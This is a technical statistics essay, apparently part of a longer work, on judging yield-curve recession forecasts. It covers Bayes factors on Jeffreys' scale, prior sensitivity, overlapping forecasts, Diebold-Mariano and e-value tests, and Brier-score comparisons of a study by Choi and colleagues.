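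### Converting the thresholds

To read per-month factors on Jeffreys' scale, we can convert each threshold $J$ for the total factor to $J^{1/n}$ per month, where $n$ is the number of test months. The table lists the converted thresholds for the study's three test periods.

| Threshold for the total | Summed log score difference | Per month, 295 months | Per month, 175 months | Per month, 55 months |
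|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 1.15 | 1.0039 | 1.0066 | 1.0212 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.0078 | 1.0132 | 1.0428 |
| 31.6 | 3.45 | 1.0118 | 1.0199 | 1.0648 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.0157 | 1.0267 | 1.0873 |

In the main test, the factor of 1.026 at 24 months totals about 2,000 to 1 over all the months, well above Jeffreys' highest threshold. If the months were independent, this would be decisive evidence for the twenty-year minus one-year spread. The factor of 0.912 at three months totals about $6\times10^{11}$ to 1 against the machine-learning model, which would also be decisive evidence for the benchmark.

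The months are not independent, so neither number correctly measures the strength of the evidence about these models. The right totals are much smaller, by an amount that depends on how the dependence is discounted. Still, the conversion shows that the published factors are not necessarily negligible. All 24 factors in the main test are in the bottom grade or below 1 as printed, but ten pass 100 when multiplied out, eight of them in favour of the benchmark. The other two favour the twenty-year and one-year pair at 24 months, with and without free coefficients, though the version with free coefficients only just passes.

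The total factor depends on the length of the test. At 24 months, the simple spread of the selected pair has nearly equal per-month factors in the three splits: 1.026, 1.029 and 1.028. Multiplied over the test months, these give about 2,000 for 295 months, 149 for 175 months (134 if computed from the rounded log scores) and 4.6 for 55 months. The totals range from "decisive" to "substantial".

The converted thresholds are still arbitrary. The seven-year minus three-month spread has a factor of 1.008 at 12 months, and the threshold for "strong" evidence is 1.0078. Because the published figure is rounded, the total factor could be anywhere from about 9 to 12. Jeffreys would not have cared about a difference that small, but whether the evidence is labelled "substantial" or "strong" depends on the fourth decimal.

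### Model weights

Choi and colleagues also support their reading with model weights. Their limit of 0.53 comes from a per-month factor of 1.114, and a total gives a very different answer:

$$\frac{1.114}{1+1.114}=0.527\qquad\qquad\frac{2000}{1+2000}=0.9995$$

The second calculation also treats the months as independent, and uses the total for the main test at 24 months. The printed factor of 1.026 gives 0.506.

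A weight computed from a per-month factor stays close to 0.5 almost regardless of forecast quality. At three months, a perfect forecaster would get 0.59, and the machine-learning model, the worst at that horizon, would get 0.48. In the check that adds an index of leading indicators to every model, Choi and colleagues take weights near 0.5 as a sign that the selected pair performs almost as well as the customary one. But at three months in that check, the machine-learning model's factor of 0.797 gives it a weight of 0.44, although it typically gave the outcome a probability of 66%, compared with 83% for the benchmark. That gap is too large to justify mixing the two forecasts almost equally.

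Weights near one half can be a real finding when they come from totals. *Bayesian Averaging, Prediction and Nonnested Model Selection* (Hong and Preston, 2008) shows that the posterior weight usually moves entirely to one model as data accumulate. It stays divided between nonnested models if they are close enough to each other, and between nested models only in a narrow range where they are close but not too close. A per-month weight can't show whether the posterior weight is moving to one model or staying divided, because it doesn't change with the length of the test.

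The 1.114 is higher than any value in the corresponding tables, as is the 1.097 that the study's text gives for the split at 2005. If these figures were right, they would strengthen the case for the alternatives. Compounded monthly, 1.114 comes to about 380 over 55 months, and 1.097 comes to about 10 million over 175 months.

### How priors affect the factor for nested models

The thresholds were made for textbook Bayes factors, and for nested models the width of the prior can decide which model wins.

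Suppose the larger model has one extra coefficient, with an estimate that is $z$ standard errors from zero. Let $s$ be the standard error, and let the prior be a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\varphi$. If the likelihood is roughly normal too, the factor for the larger model is

$$B\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\varphi^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\varphi^2}{s^2+\varphi^2}\right)$$

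The exponential rewards the better fit, and the fraction in front penalizes spreading the prior over values that the data rule out. Making an already wide prior ten times wider leaves the exponential almost unchanged but divides the factor by ten. With a wide enough prior, the factor favors the simpler model whatever the data show, even if the prior was chosen to be neutral. Kass and Raftery call this Bartlett's paradox, after a 1957 paper.

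The customary pair at 12 months is a realistic example. Giving each yield its own coefficient adds an effect of −0.179 for the level of short-term rates and improves the fit by 0.009 a month, or 3.7 points over the 415 training months. If those months were independent, $z$ would be about 2.7 and $s$ about 0.066. The table gives the factor from the training months under three priors, and the estimate from combining each prior with the training data.

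| Standard deviation of the prior | Factor for the larger model | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.1 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 2.7 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.27 | −0.18 |

Depending on the prior, the same data give substantial evidence for the larger model, evidence hardly worth mentioning, or substantial evidence for the benchmark. The last prior is unreasonable because it treats it as ordinary for one extra point on interest rates to multiply the odds of recession by 22,000. The first two priors are both defensible, but they put the evidence in different Jeffreys grades.

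More data don't remove the problem. Hong and Preston show that in large samples the logarithm of a model's averaged likelihood is approximately

$$\ln L(\hat\beta)+\ln\pi(\beta_0)-\frac d2\ln T+\text{constant}$$

where $L(\hat\beta)$ is the maximised likelihood, $\pi(\beta_0)$ is the prior density at the best parameter values, $d$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of observations. If one model is better, the likelihood gap eventually dwarfs the prior term, but the prior term itself never shrinks. When estimating a coefficient, by contrast, the prior hardly matters once there are enough data.

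Simpson, who wrote with Gelman and Michael Betancourt about choosing priors, objects that Bayes factors depend on the entire prior, including implausible parameter values. Simpson prefers to compare predictions made after fitting the models to data. Kass and Raftery keep the Bayes factor but recommend recomputing it under different priors, for example by halving and doubling the prior's width. For a class of models that includes the logit, they cite 1 to 5 as a reasonable range for the prior's standard deviation when the predictors are rescaled. When one model has one extra coefficient, moving across that range can change the Bayes factor up to fivefold, which is more than one grade on Jeffreys' scale.

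Another option is the Schwarz criterion, which doesn't require a prior. It approximates the log Bayes factor by the gain in maximised log likelihood minus $\tfrac12\ln n$ for each extra parameter, or about 3.0 points for 415 months. At 12 months the larger model gains 3.7 points and is slightly favoured, by about 2 to 1. At 15 months it gains only about 1.7, so the benchmark is favoured by roughly 4 to 1, without any test months. Kass and Raftery recommend the criterion as a standard reference but warn that it is rough and that $n$ must be chosen carefully when observations don't all add the same amount of information.

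A training sample reduces the influence of the prior while keeping the averaging. The forecaster combines the prior with the training data, uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the test months, and computes the factor from the test months alone. Kass and Raftery trace the idea to work by Lempers in 1971 and mention later versions called partial, intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors. The factor for the training months varies 33-fold across the three priors, but the last column of the table shows that all three models start the test period with nearly the same coefficient, so their factors for the test months will be nearly the same too.

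This works only if the training sample is informative, and with only five recessions in it, the prior could still matter. If the 415 months contain no more information than 35 independent ones, about one a year, the standard error rises to about 0.23 and the three priors give estimates of −0.08, −0.17 and −0.18. A forecaster using the narrowest prior would then begin the test with an estimated effect less than half as large as under either of the other two.

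Choi and colleagues use a single fitted value for each coefficient, so their Bayes factors don't depend on the width of a prior. The prior odds between the models still matter, and they assume even odds when they compute their weights.

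## Allowing for overlapping forecasts and few recessions

The per-month factor does not reflect how long an advantage lasted, and the naive total counts every month as independent evidence. The actual strength of the evidence is between the two. Year-ahead forecasts made in March and April use almost the same yield curve, and their outcomes usually belong to the same recession or expansion, so the April forecast adds little evidence to the March one.

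### Multiplying long-range forecasts

Multiplying the probabilities from monthly forecasts gives the probability of the whole sequence only if each forecast can use all the earlier outcomes. A 12-month-ahead forecast for February can't use January's outcome, because it is made the previous February.

Suppose forecaster A gives a 40% chance of recession for both January and February, and forecaster B gives 20% for both. Both forecasters think that if one month is in recession, the other almost certainly will be too. A recession then covers both months. Multiplying the monthly ratios gives 2 × 2 = 4 in favour of A. But A gave the pair of months a probability of nearly 40% and B nearly 20%, so the true Bayes factor is close to 2. With twelve such months, the product would be 4,096, but the true factor would still be about 2.

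This is why Pajor and colleagues deny that summed multi-step scores have a direct Bayesian meaning. Their alternative multiplies two ratios. For a forecast made $s$ periods into the test, about an outcome $k$ periods later, it is

$$\underbrace{\frac{p_A(y_{T+s+k}\mid\text{data to }T+s)}{p_B(y_{T+s+k}\mid\text{data to }T+s)}}_{\text{forecasting part}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\prod_{l=1}^{s}\frac{p_A(y_{T+l}\mid\text{data to }T+l-1)}{p_B(y_{T+l}\mid\text{data to }T+l-1)}}_{\text{updating part}}$$

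The forecasting part compares the two models' long-range forecasts. The updating part is an ordinary Bayes factor, built from one-step forecasts of every outcome between the start of the test and the forecast date. Their product is the factor by which the odds between the models should have changed after those outcomes and the one being forecast. Pajor and colleagues average the logarithm of this product over all the forecast dates.

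The two parts can favour different models. In one of their invented examples, the odds start at 2 to 1 in favour of one model. Its long-range forecasts are better by a factor of about 1.8 on average, but it does worse by a factor of ten at each one-step update. The average odds end at about 9 to 1 against it.

They also tried the method on two simulated data sets with a known true model, using 175 observations for training and 100 for testing. On the forecasting part alone, a wrong model ranked first at horizons of five to eight steps in one data set and four to six in the other. Its margin was at most 0.010 on a base-10 log scale, or about 2% per forecast. With the updating part included, the true model ranked first at all eight horizons in both data sets. With only two simulated data sets, margins as small as 2% could easily be luck.

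The same thing happened on a larger scale with US data. Pajor and colleagues compared 17 models of unemployment, inflation and interest rates on the 56 quarters from 2002 to 2015. The best model one quarter ahead ranked eighth at eight quarters, behind a top model that had ranked eleventh at one quarter. When they compared these two models directly at eight quarters, the latter gave the better forecast on 33 of 49 dates, with an average factor of 1.21 per forecast in its favour. When they included the updating part, the average factor was 486 to 1 in favour of the model that was best at one quarter.

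Nearly all of the 486 comes from the one-quarter forecasts. The eight-quarter ranking has a correlation of 0.995 with the one-quarter ranking when updating is included and 0.436 when it is not. So the combined measure is a good guide to which model describes the economy better. A forecaster who only wants the best eight-quarter forecasts should still look at the forecasting part.

The method doesn't work for the yield study because calculating the updating part requires one-step forecasts. Choi and colleagues fitted a separate logit for each horizon, and none of the logits forecasts one month ahead. Clark and McCracken (2013), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, call forecasts from separate models for each horizon direct forecasts, as opposed to iterated forecasts, which a single model builds one step at a time.

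### One wrong call counted twelve times

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of recession for twelve months in a row, and no recession comes. A constant forecast of 14% gave each outcome 0.86 / 0.30 = 2.87 times the probability that the model did. Over the year this multiplies to

$$2.87^{12}\approx300{,}000$$

That would normally be enough to reject the model for good. But the model arguably made one wrong call, that a recession was coming, and repeated it for a year. If that call is counted only once, the evidence against the model is 2.87 to 1. A forecaster who gives a 70% probability expects to be wrong three times in ten, so a single failure is not surprising.

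Counting a year as one forecast can overcorrect. If a recession begins halfway through the year, a model that raised its probabilities at the right time should score better for it. Twelve monthly forecasts hold more information than one forecast, but probably much less than twelve independent ones.

### The inversion of 2022 to 2024

The ten-year minus three-month spread turned negative in November 2022. By May 2023, as Benzinga's *US Economy Alarmed* reported, the New York Fed's model gave a recession probability of more than 70%, the highest since 1982. With the model's published coefficients, this corresponds to a spread of about −1.7 points. (Benzinga describes the figure as the chance of a recession within the next year, but the model forecasts a single month, in this case May 2024.)

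Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities in Light of the Ever-Receding Recession* compared three models, and the one using only the spread gave the highest probabilities, with a peak for May 2024. The other two, one with more predictors and one that removed the term premium (the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds), never went above 50%. But adding a variable didn't always keep the probability low. The larger of the two models in Liberty Street Economics, which includes the gap between the three-month yield and its own three-year average, gave an 83% chance in late 2023 that a recession would start within a year.

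No recession followed. Econbrowser (2024) listed four possible explanations that June: the recession had begun but didn't yet show in the data, it was still on its way, the model was wrong, or the miss was due to chance. The first is now very unlikely, because the NBER has announced the start of every recession since 1980 within about a year and hasn't dated one in 2023 or 2024. As for the second, a recession that began in late 2026 would be too late to count as a success for year-ahead forecasts made in 2023.

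Choosing between a wrong model and bad luck is harder. Chinn and Ferrara's work, summarised on Econbrowser, supports the idea that the model left something out. Besides the debt service ratio, they tried adding the expected change in unemployment and using the federal funds rate as the short rate. This brought the probability for 2024 below their 40% threshold, but the enlarged model missed the 2008-09 recession. Adjusting for the term premium made little difference. They report that the fit of the spread-only model falls from 0.33 on data before 2020 to 0.26 on the full sample. That drop reflects the pandemic recession as well as the false alarm, and the measure counts each month of the false alarm separately.

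The naive total would count this episode heavily against the spread. In the New York Fed's model, a flat curve gives a recession probability of about 30%, and an inverted curve gives a higher one. Over 24 months without a recession, forecasts of 30% would lose to a constant forecast of 14% by about 140 to 1, and forecasts of 50% would lose by about 450,000 to 1. If the 24 months are counted as a single forecast, the losses are 1.2 to 1 and 1.7 to 1.

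Judged by inversions instead of months, the episode makes the spread less reliable but not useless. Phillips counts eight correct signals out of eight between 1969 and 2020. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record before taking the share of successes, the chance that the next signal would be correct was 9/10. After the miss it is 9/11, or 82%. Starting the count with the false alarm of 1966 lowers it to 75%.

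A test's end date also matters. Coe and Vahey found in favour of the spread using forecasts up to the end of 2023. In year-ahead forecasts, an inversion that began in November 2022 affects only predictions for November 2023 onwards, so their test includes very little of the false alarm.

This spread gives no comparable warning in late 2026. It was 0.22 points in November 2025, and the New York Fed used that to calculate a 25% chance of recession for November 2026. By late September 2026 it had risen to about one point, which implies a 12% chance under the same coefficients. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures on Oct. 22* (2026) reports no alarm on any of its four gauges. The ten-year minus two-year spread is much closer to inverting. It was 0.19 points on 1 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10Y-2Y Treasury Spread Narrows to +19 Basis Points, Raising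 Recession Signal Risk* (2026), but the benchmark's coefficients don't apply to that spread.

### A rough discount

A simple way to allow for overlap is to count only some of the months. Two 24-month forecasts made 24 months apart cover separate stretches of the future, so a forecaster might use one month in 24. There are 24 possible starting months, each with its own Bayes factor. The geometric average of those factors is the 24th root of the naive total, so there is no need to pick a starting month. For the twenty-year minus one-year spread, 2,000 to 1 becomes

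$$\exp\left(\frac{7.7}{24}\right)\approx1.4$$

The table applies two such discounts to the yield study's results as illustrations, not as estimates of how much independent information the months contain.

| Comparison with the benchmark | Every month counted | One month per horizon | One month in 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary pair with free coefficients, 3 months ahead | 400 billion to 1 against | 7,600 to 1 against | 3.1 to 1 against |
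| Customary pair with free coefficients, 12 months ahead | 2,000 to 1 against | 1.9 to 1 against | 1.4 to 1 against |
| Twenty-year minus one-year spread, 24 months ahead | 2,000 to 1 for | 1.4 to 1 for | 1.4 to 1 for |

The three-month result depends heavily on the discount. Counting one month in three removes the overlap between forecasts, but a recession usually lasts longer than three months and interest rates drift for years, so the middle column probably discounts too little at short horizons. Counting one month in 24 may discount too much there, and it nearly eliminates the study's strongest result.

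After the harsher discount, all three results fall in Jeffreys' lowest grade. Choi and colleagues reached the same conclusion, but a discounted total, unlike their per-month factor, still grows with the length of the test. Even so, if the 24-month gain continued at the same rate, the discounted factor would take about 177 years of test months to reach 10.

### Testing the average difference

Economists more often ask whether the average score difference could be chance. Let $\bar d$ be the new model's average log score minus the benchmark's over $n$ test months. The Diebold-Mariano test, as Lerch and colleagues describe it, divides the difference by an estimate of its standard error:

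$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt n}\qquad\qquad\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the monthly differences, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ months apart. If good months for the new model come in runs, the covariances are positive and the standard error grows. The sum stops at $k-1$ because the errors of ideal $k$-month forecasts are uncorrelated once they are $k$ or more months apart. If both models are equally good, $t$ follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

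The Amisano-Giacomini test uses the same kind of statistic for log scores and lets the forecaster weight some outcomes more than others. It is the Diebold-Mariano test on log scores when the weights are equal, but unequal weights can reward exaggerated forecasts, as they do in the yield study.

Lerch and colleagues take a second estimator of the standard error from Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk. It gives less weight to covariances at longer lags and stops at the fourth root of $n$. For 295 months the fourth root is about 4, and the weight at four months is zero, so the estimator leaves out all dependence beyond three months, which is far too short a range for 24-month forecasts.

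Choi and colleagues don't publish monthly scores, so to illustrate the effect, suppose that the whole 24-month gain of the twenty-year minus one-year spread came in equal amounts from the 31 recession months. These form runs of 8, 18 and 5 months in the study's coding.

| Dependence allowed for | $t$ |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Up to 3 months, with declining weights | 3.2 |
| Up to 23 months, with full weights | 1.9 |

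The evidence from the same scores can look overwhelming, clearly significant or not quite significant, depending on how the standard error is calculated. Even the last result overstates the evidence, because it relies on a large-sample normal approximation and all the evidence comes from three recessions.

Resampling doesn't solve this problem either. In the research behind their Liberty Street Economics post, Crump and Gospodinov resampled historical yields and output growth in blocks 999 times to see how much their recession probabilities depend on the history that happened to occur. Their 51% probability for April 2025 has a 68% interval from 39% to 64%. They attribute much of this uncertainty to there having been only twelve recessions since the Second World War. A forecaster who resampled whole episodes in the yield study's test would have only three to draw from, which gives ten different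 combinations.

### Why nested models need different tests

The usual theory does not hold when the larger model contains the benchmark. Suppose the level of interest rates has no effect once the spread is known. With perfect estimates, the extra coefficient would be zero, and the two models would give identical forecasts every month. The score difference would then have zero mean and zero variance, so the test statistic would be zero divided by zero. In real samples, the difference consists only of estimation error, and $t$ need not follow a normal distribution.

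Clark and McCracken distinguish whether the models would be equally accurate with their true coefficients from whether they are equally accurate with coefficients estimated from the available data. An extra predictor with a real effect would improve forecasts if its true coefficient were known, but it may make them worse if that coefficient is hard to estimate.

To answer the question about true coefficients when the models are nested, the forecaster needs critical values from simulation or a bootstrap. This means generating many artificial histories in which the benchmark is true, refitting both models on each, and checking how often the score difference is at least as large as the actual one. When Clark and McCracken simulated data with no true difference, tests of this kind at the 10% level rejected close to 10% of the time. Their models forecast continuous series such as output growth.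 For recessions, the artificial histories would also have to contain realistic runs of recession months, which a plain logit that draws each month separately wouldn't produce.

Giacomini and White address the question about estimated coefficients. They test the whole forecasting method, including the estimation window and the errors it causes. Estimation error then doesn't vanish as the sample grows, which keeps the variance above zero and makes a test based on the normal distribution valid even for nested models. Clark and McCracken warn that the theory covers rolling windows but not expanding ones, although the test behaved reasonably with expanding windows in their simulations.

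Giacomini and White also allow the comparison to depend on what forecasters knew at the time. In the yield study, a forecaster could check whether free coefficients do worse when short-term rates are low, since rates are known on the forecast date. This would test the low-rate explanation more directly than comparing averages over the whole period.

The yield study's fixed split makes testing simpler. Because the coefficients are frozen at their 1995 values, the models are two fixed formulas, and a test can compare how well they predicted. The result applies to those coefficients, though, and is only weak evidence about whether the level of rates matters.

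### E-values for recession forecasts

All these tests rely on large samples and a test period fixed in advance. Recession forecasters have few recessions to test on, and they tend to repeat the tests whenever a new recession arrives or an expected one does not. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, propose a method that allows for both.

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the benchmark is at least as good as the new model. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the benchmark at odds that offer no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. The e-value is the number of dollars the sceptic ends up with. By Markov's inequality, the chance of ending up with $20 or more under the null hypothesis is at most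 one in twenty, so an e-value of 20 or more rejects it at the 5% level.

To set the odds for one month, suppose the benchmark gives recession probability $p$ and the new model gives a higher probability $q$. There is a true probability at which both have the same expected log score:

$$\kappa=\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\Big/\;\ln\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 20%, $\kappa$ is 14.5%. The sceptic chooses a probability $\pi$ above this, say 20%. This multiplies the stake by $\pi/\kappa=1.38$ in a recession month and by $(1-\pi)/(1-\kappa)=0.94$ in any other month. The ordinary likelihood ratios would be 2 and 0.89. They are further from 1 because they test a stronger null hypothesis, that the benchmark is at least as good under every proper score, while the e-value tests only the log score.

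For one-month-ahead forecasts, Henzi and Ziegel multiply the monthly e-values. For longer horizons, they split the forecasts into chains, with the forecasts in each chain one full horizon apart. They multiply the e-values within each chain, then take the arithmetic mean of the products. At a 24-month horizon, there are 24 chains of about twelve forecasts each. This method is close to the rough discount above, but it comes with a guarantee about the error rate.

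The guarantee can greatly reduce the measured evidence for a new model. None of the three recessions in the yield study's test lasted 24 months, so each chain contains at most one month from each recession. Suppose the new model assigned a 20% probability and the benchmark 10% in every recession month, and they agreed at all other times. The e-value couldn't exceed $1.38^3$, about 2.6. The naive Bayes factor, which counts all 31 recession months, would be $2^{31}$, about two billion.

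Henzi and Ziegel grade e-values with Jeffreys's cut-offs, as Vovk and Wang suggested. The last column of the table follows from Markov's inequality.

| E-value | Evidence against the null hypothesis | Chance of exceeding the lower limit if the null is true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | None | |
| 1 to 3.16 | Poor | |
| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial | At most 32% |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong | At most 10% |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong | At most 3.2% |
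| Above 100 | Decisive | At most 1% |

The null hypothesis is that the benchmark was at least as good as the new model on every forecast date, given what was known then. Rejecting it means that the new model was better some of the time, which is a weaker claim than being better on average.

Henzi and Ziegel also measured how much repeated checking raises the rate of false rejections. They ran an ordinary t-test at the 5% level on 600 simulated forecasts where neither method was better. A user who also checked after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts, and stopped at the first significant result, rejected the null hypothesis 12% of the time. With a test based on e-values, the error rate stays below 5% however often the user checks. With long horizons, the user also has to allow for forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown, and the NBER's delays would increase their number.

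E-values have lower power than the ordinary test, so they more often miss real differences. In a study of rain forecasts, two statistical methods had Brier scores of 0.161 and 0.171 for Brussels Airport five days ahead, based on about 1,700 daily forecasts. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.0002, but the e-value was 17, just short of the 20 needed for the 5% level. An e-value below 20 from a test with three recessions is therefore weak evidence against a new model.

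### Why scoring only recessions doesn't help

Even if expansions add many repetitive months and recessions are what matter, scoring only the recession months would reward forecasters for always predicting a high chance of recession. Someone who forecast a 90% chance every month would average −0.105 in the yield study's 31 recession months, a score that no serious model could match. Over all 295 months, the same forecaster would average −2.07, much worse than the −0.342 for the constant 14% forecast.

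Lerch and colleagues call this reward for always predicting disaster the forecaster's dilemma. They mention the scientists tried in Italy for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A court convicted six of them in 2012, and they were not acquitted until 2015.

The problem is worst when events are hard to predict. In their simulations, an honest forecaster with very good information beat an exaggerating one even when scored only on the extreme cases, but lost on those cases when the information was weaker. Recession forecasts from the yield curve rely on weaker information, especially at horizons where the benchmark barely beats a constant forecast.

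A forecaster can safely select months using information known on the forecast date. For example, the test could include only months for which at least one model gave a recession probability of 30% or more. This would include both warnings that came true and false alarms, such as those for 2023 and 2024. For heavy rain, Henzi and Ziegel similarly compared two forecasting methods only on days when at least one gave a probability of 50% or more.

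### Checking episode by episode

No formula makes up for having only three recessions, but a forecaster can show which periods produce a score difference. The simplest way is to plot the running total of the new model's monthly log score minus the benchmark's, with recessions shaded. A steady rise through several recessions and expansions suggests a lasting advantage. If the line is flat apart from one jump in 2008, the result depends on that one event, however large the total.

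The next step is to split the total by episode, grouping each recession with the expansion before it. The groups have to cover the whole test so that early warnings and false alarms are counted. Choi and colleagues' published averages allow a rough split. Their three test periods start in 1996, 2006 and 2016 and all end in July 2020, so subtracting one total from another gives three parts with one recession in each.

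| Test months | Recession | Twenty-year minus one-year spread, 24 months ahead | Customary pair with free coefficients, 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2005 | 2001 | +2.7 | −7.2 |
| 2006 to 2015 | 2008-09 | +3.5 | −18.7 |
| 2016 to July 2020 | 2020 | +1.5 | −0.9 |
| Total | | +7.7 | −26.8 |

The split is only approximate because Choi and colleagues refitted the models for each test. By 2015 the estimated effect of the level of rates had roughly halved, so the last column probably understates the loss from the 1995 coefficients after 2016 and overstates it in the decade before. Even so, the loss from free coefficients seems to come largely from the years around the financial crisis, when short-term rates fell to near zero. The gain from the twenty-year minus one-year spread is more evenly distributed over time.

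The last step is to drop one recession at a time, together with its expansion, and check whether the results hold. Without the middle period, the new spread's lead falls from 7.7 to 4.2 log points, and the loss from free coefficients falls from 26.8 to 8.1. Dropping any one period leaves the sign of both results unchanged. Removing the pandemic recession, the most suspect of the three, makes little difference to either total.

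The new spread therefore did better in all three periods. If it were no better than the benchmark, with an even and independent chance of doing better in each period, it would still do better in all three one time in eight. Five out of five would be needed to bring that chance below 5%. Since 1945, the average contraction and expansion have together lasted about 75 months, so a test with five recessions would take about 31 years. Extending the existing test to 2026 would add the inversion of 2022 to 2024, when the spread that gave the weaker warning would score better.

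## Checking the ranking with relative mean squared error

Two proper scores can rank the same pair of models differently, so a forecaster who has compared recession models with the log score can repeat the comparison with a second proper score to see whether the ranking depends on the choice of score. The second score is usually the mean squared error, which penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much less than the log score does. Choi and colleagues also made this check, but report it only in a footnote.

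### The Brier score and RM

A recession forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64 if a recession comes and 0.2² = 0.04 if none does. The average over the test months is the Brier score. Dividing a model's Brier score by the benchmark's gives the relative mean squared error, RM:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{t}(p_t-y_t)^2\qquad\qquad \text{RM}=\frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

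Lower Brier scores are better, so an RM below 1 favours the model, whereas a per-month factor below 1 favours the benchmark. (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes. This doubles every Brier score but leaves RM unchanged.)

If the true chance of recession is $q$ and the forecaster announces $p$, the expected squared error is

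$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when $p=q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Without squaring, the error would be one minus the probability given to the outcome, which would reward ruling out recessions, as the linear score does.

The first term also keeps RM close to 1. Suppose the yield spread correctly implies a 20% chance of recession in certain months, and a second indicator splits those months into two equal groups with true chances of 10% and 30%. The second indicator adds valuable information but lowers the Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.15, which gives an RM of 0.94.

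The squared error for one month is at most 1. In the yield study's main test, a forecast of exactly zero in a recession month adds only 1/295, or 0.0034, to the Brier score, but it makes the average log score minus infinity. The Brier score can therefore compare models that sometimes forecast zero, without an arbitrary floor on their probabilities.

### The yield study's check

Choi and colleagues report that the RMs are mostly above 1 and that the smallest is 0.964. They conclude that no model's forecast error is much smaller than the benchmark's. They offer the full results on request but did not publish a table, so readers can't tell which model or horizon produced the 0.964, or whether any comparison reversed.

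The summary is consistent with the log scores. Of the 24 per-month factors in the main test, 15 favour the benchmark, seven favour the alternative and two are 1.000. If the Brier score agreed with the log score in every case, most RMs would be above 1, as reported. But most could also be above 1 if the two scores disagreed on several of the comparisons.

An RM of 0.964 means that the model's squared error was 3.6% lower than the benchmark's. A constant forecast of 14% has a total squared error of about 28 over the main test. If the benchmark's total was similar, the reduction was about one unit, the same as changing one month's forecast from completely wrong to completely right. A gain this small can still come from real information. For example, a second indicator that correctly split months with a 20% risk into equal groups with risks of about 12% and 28% would also give an RM of 0.964.

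Like the per-month factor, RM doesn't grow with the length of the test, so it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. The two constant forecasts that illustrated the effect of low interest rates, 14% and 2.6%, have Brier scores of 0.095 and 0.100 over the main test, so the lower forecast has an RM of 1.05 against the higher one. Its per-month factor is 0.94. Both numbers show that the lower forecast was somewhat worse, but neither reflects the naive total factor of about 250 million against it.

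Summing the squared errors doesn't give a Bayes factor. Krüger and Ziegel (2019) note in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* that squared error corresponds to the log likelihood of a normal distribution with known variance, which outcomes of 0 and 1 don't follow. A Diebold-Mariano test works on squared errors as well as on log scores, but it would use the same forecasts and three recessions. So when relative mean squared error and the log score agree, the ranking depends less on the choice of score, but the agreement adds no independent evidence.

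### When the two scores must agree

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, study forecasters who use their information perfectly. Let $R$ be the true chance of recession given a small set of information, such as the yield spread, and let $P$ be the true chance given that information and something more. The forecaster with more information does at least as well on average under every strictly proper score. For the Brier score and the log score, the expected gains are

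$$E\big[(P-R)^2\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad E\left[P\ln\frac PR+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-R}\right]$$

Neither the expected reduction in mean squared error nor the expected gain in log predictive likelihood can be negative, and both are zero only if the extra information never changes the forecast. For the indicator that splits a 20% risk into 10% and 30%, mean squared error falls by 0.010 and log predictive likelihood rises by 0.032 per month, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.03 per month.

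Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, turns this into a rule about rankings. A ranking by one proper score holds for all of them if three conditions are met:

- the information behind one forecast includes all the information behind the other
- neither model contains estimation error
- each model is correctly specified, so it gives the true probability for the information it uses

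If any of these three conditions fails, the ranking may depend on which score is used. The rule applies to expected scores, so in a short test two scores can disagree by chance even when all three conditions hold.

Under ideal conditions and with a very long test, the RM check would be redundant. Patton acknowledges that different scores can have different sampling errors, so a second score may still help in a short test. When those conditions fail, as they do for recession models, RM and the log score can rank the models differently without either ranking being wrong, because they weight errors differently.

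### Which conditions recession models break

The benchmark and the model with free coefficients on the same two yields meet the first condition, because the two yields determine the benchmark's spread. The benchmark and the model with the seven-year minus three-month spread don't, because neither spread can be calculated from the other.

Suppose 10% of months are recession months and two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, so that when either forecasts a 30% chance of recession, one follows 30% of the time, and likewise for any other probability. The first can recognise safe periods, and forecasts 1% in half of all months and 19% in the other half. The second can recognise a crisis, and forecasts 90% in 2% of months and about 8.4% in the rest.

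| Forecaster | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises safe periods | −0.271 | 0.082 |
| Recognises a crisis | −0.288 | 0.077 |

The log score ranks the first forecaster higher and the Brier score ranks the second higher, though neither forecaster has made a mistake. Patton gives a similar example for a continuous variable, in which one forecaster sees a weak everyday signal and another sees a rare but large crisis signal.

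Krüger and Ziegel show that one calibrated forecast beats another under every proper score if its probabilities are more spread out in a precise sense, even when their information isn't nested. In the table's example, neither forecaster meets this condition, because one's probabilities go lower and the other's go higher.

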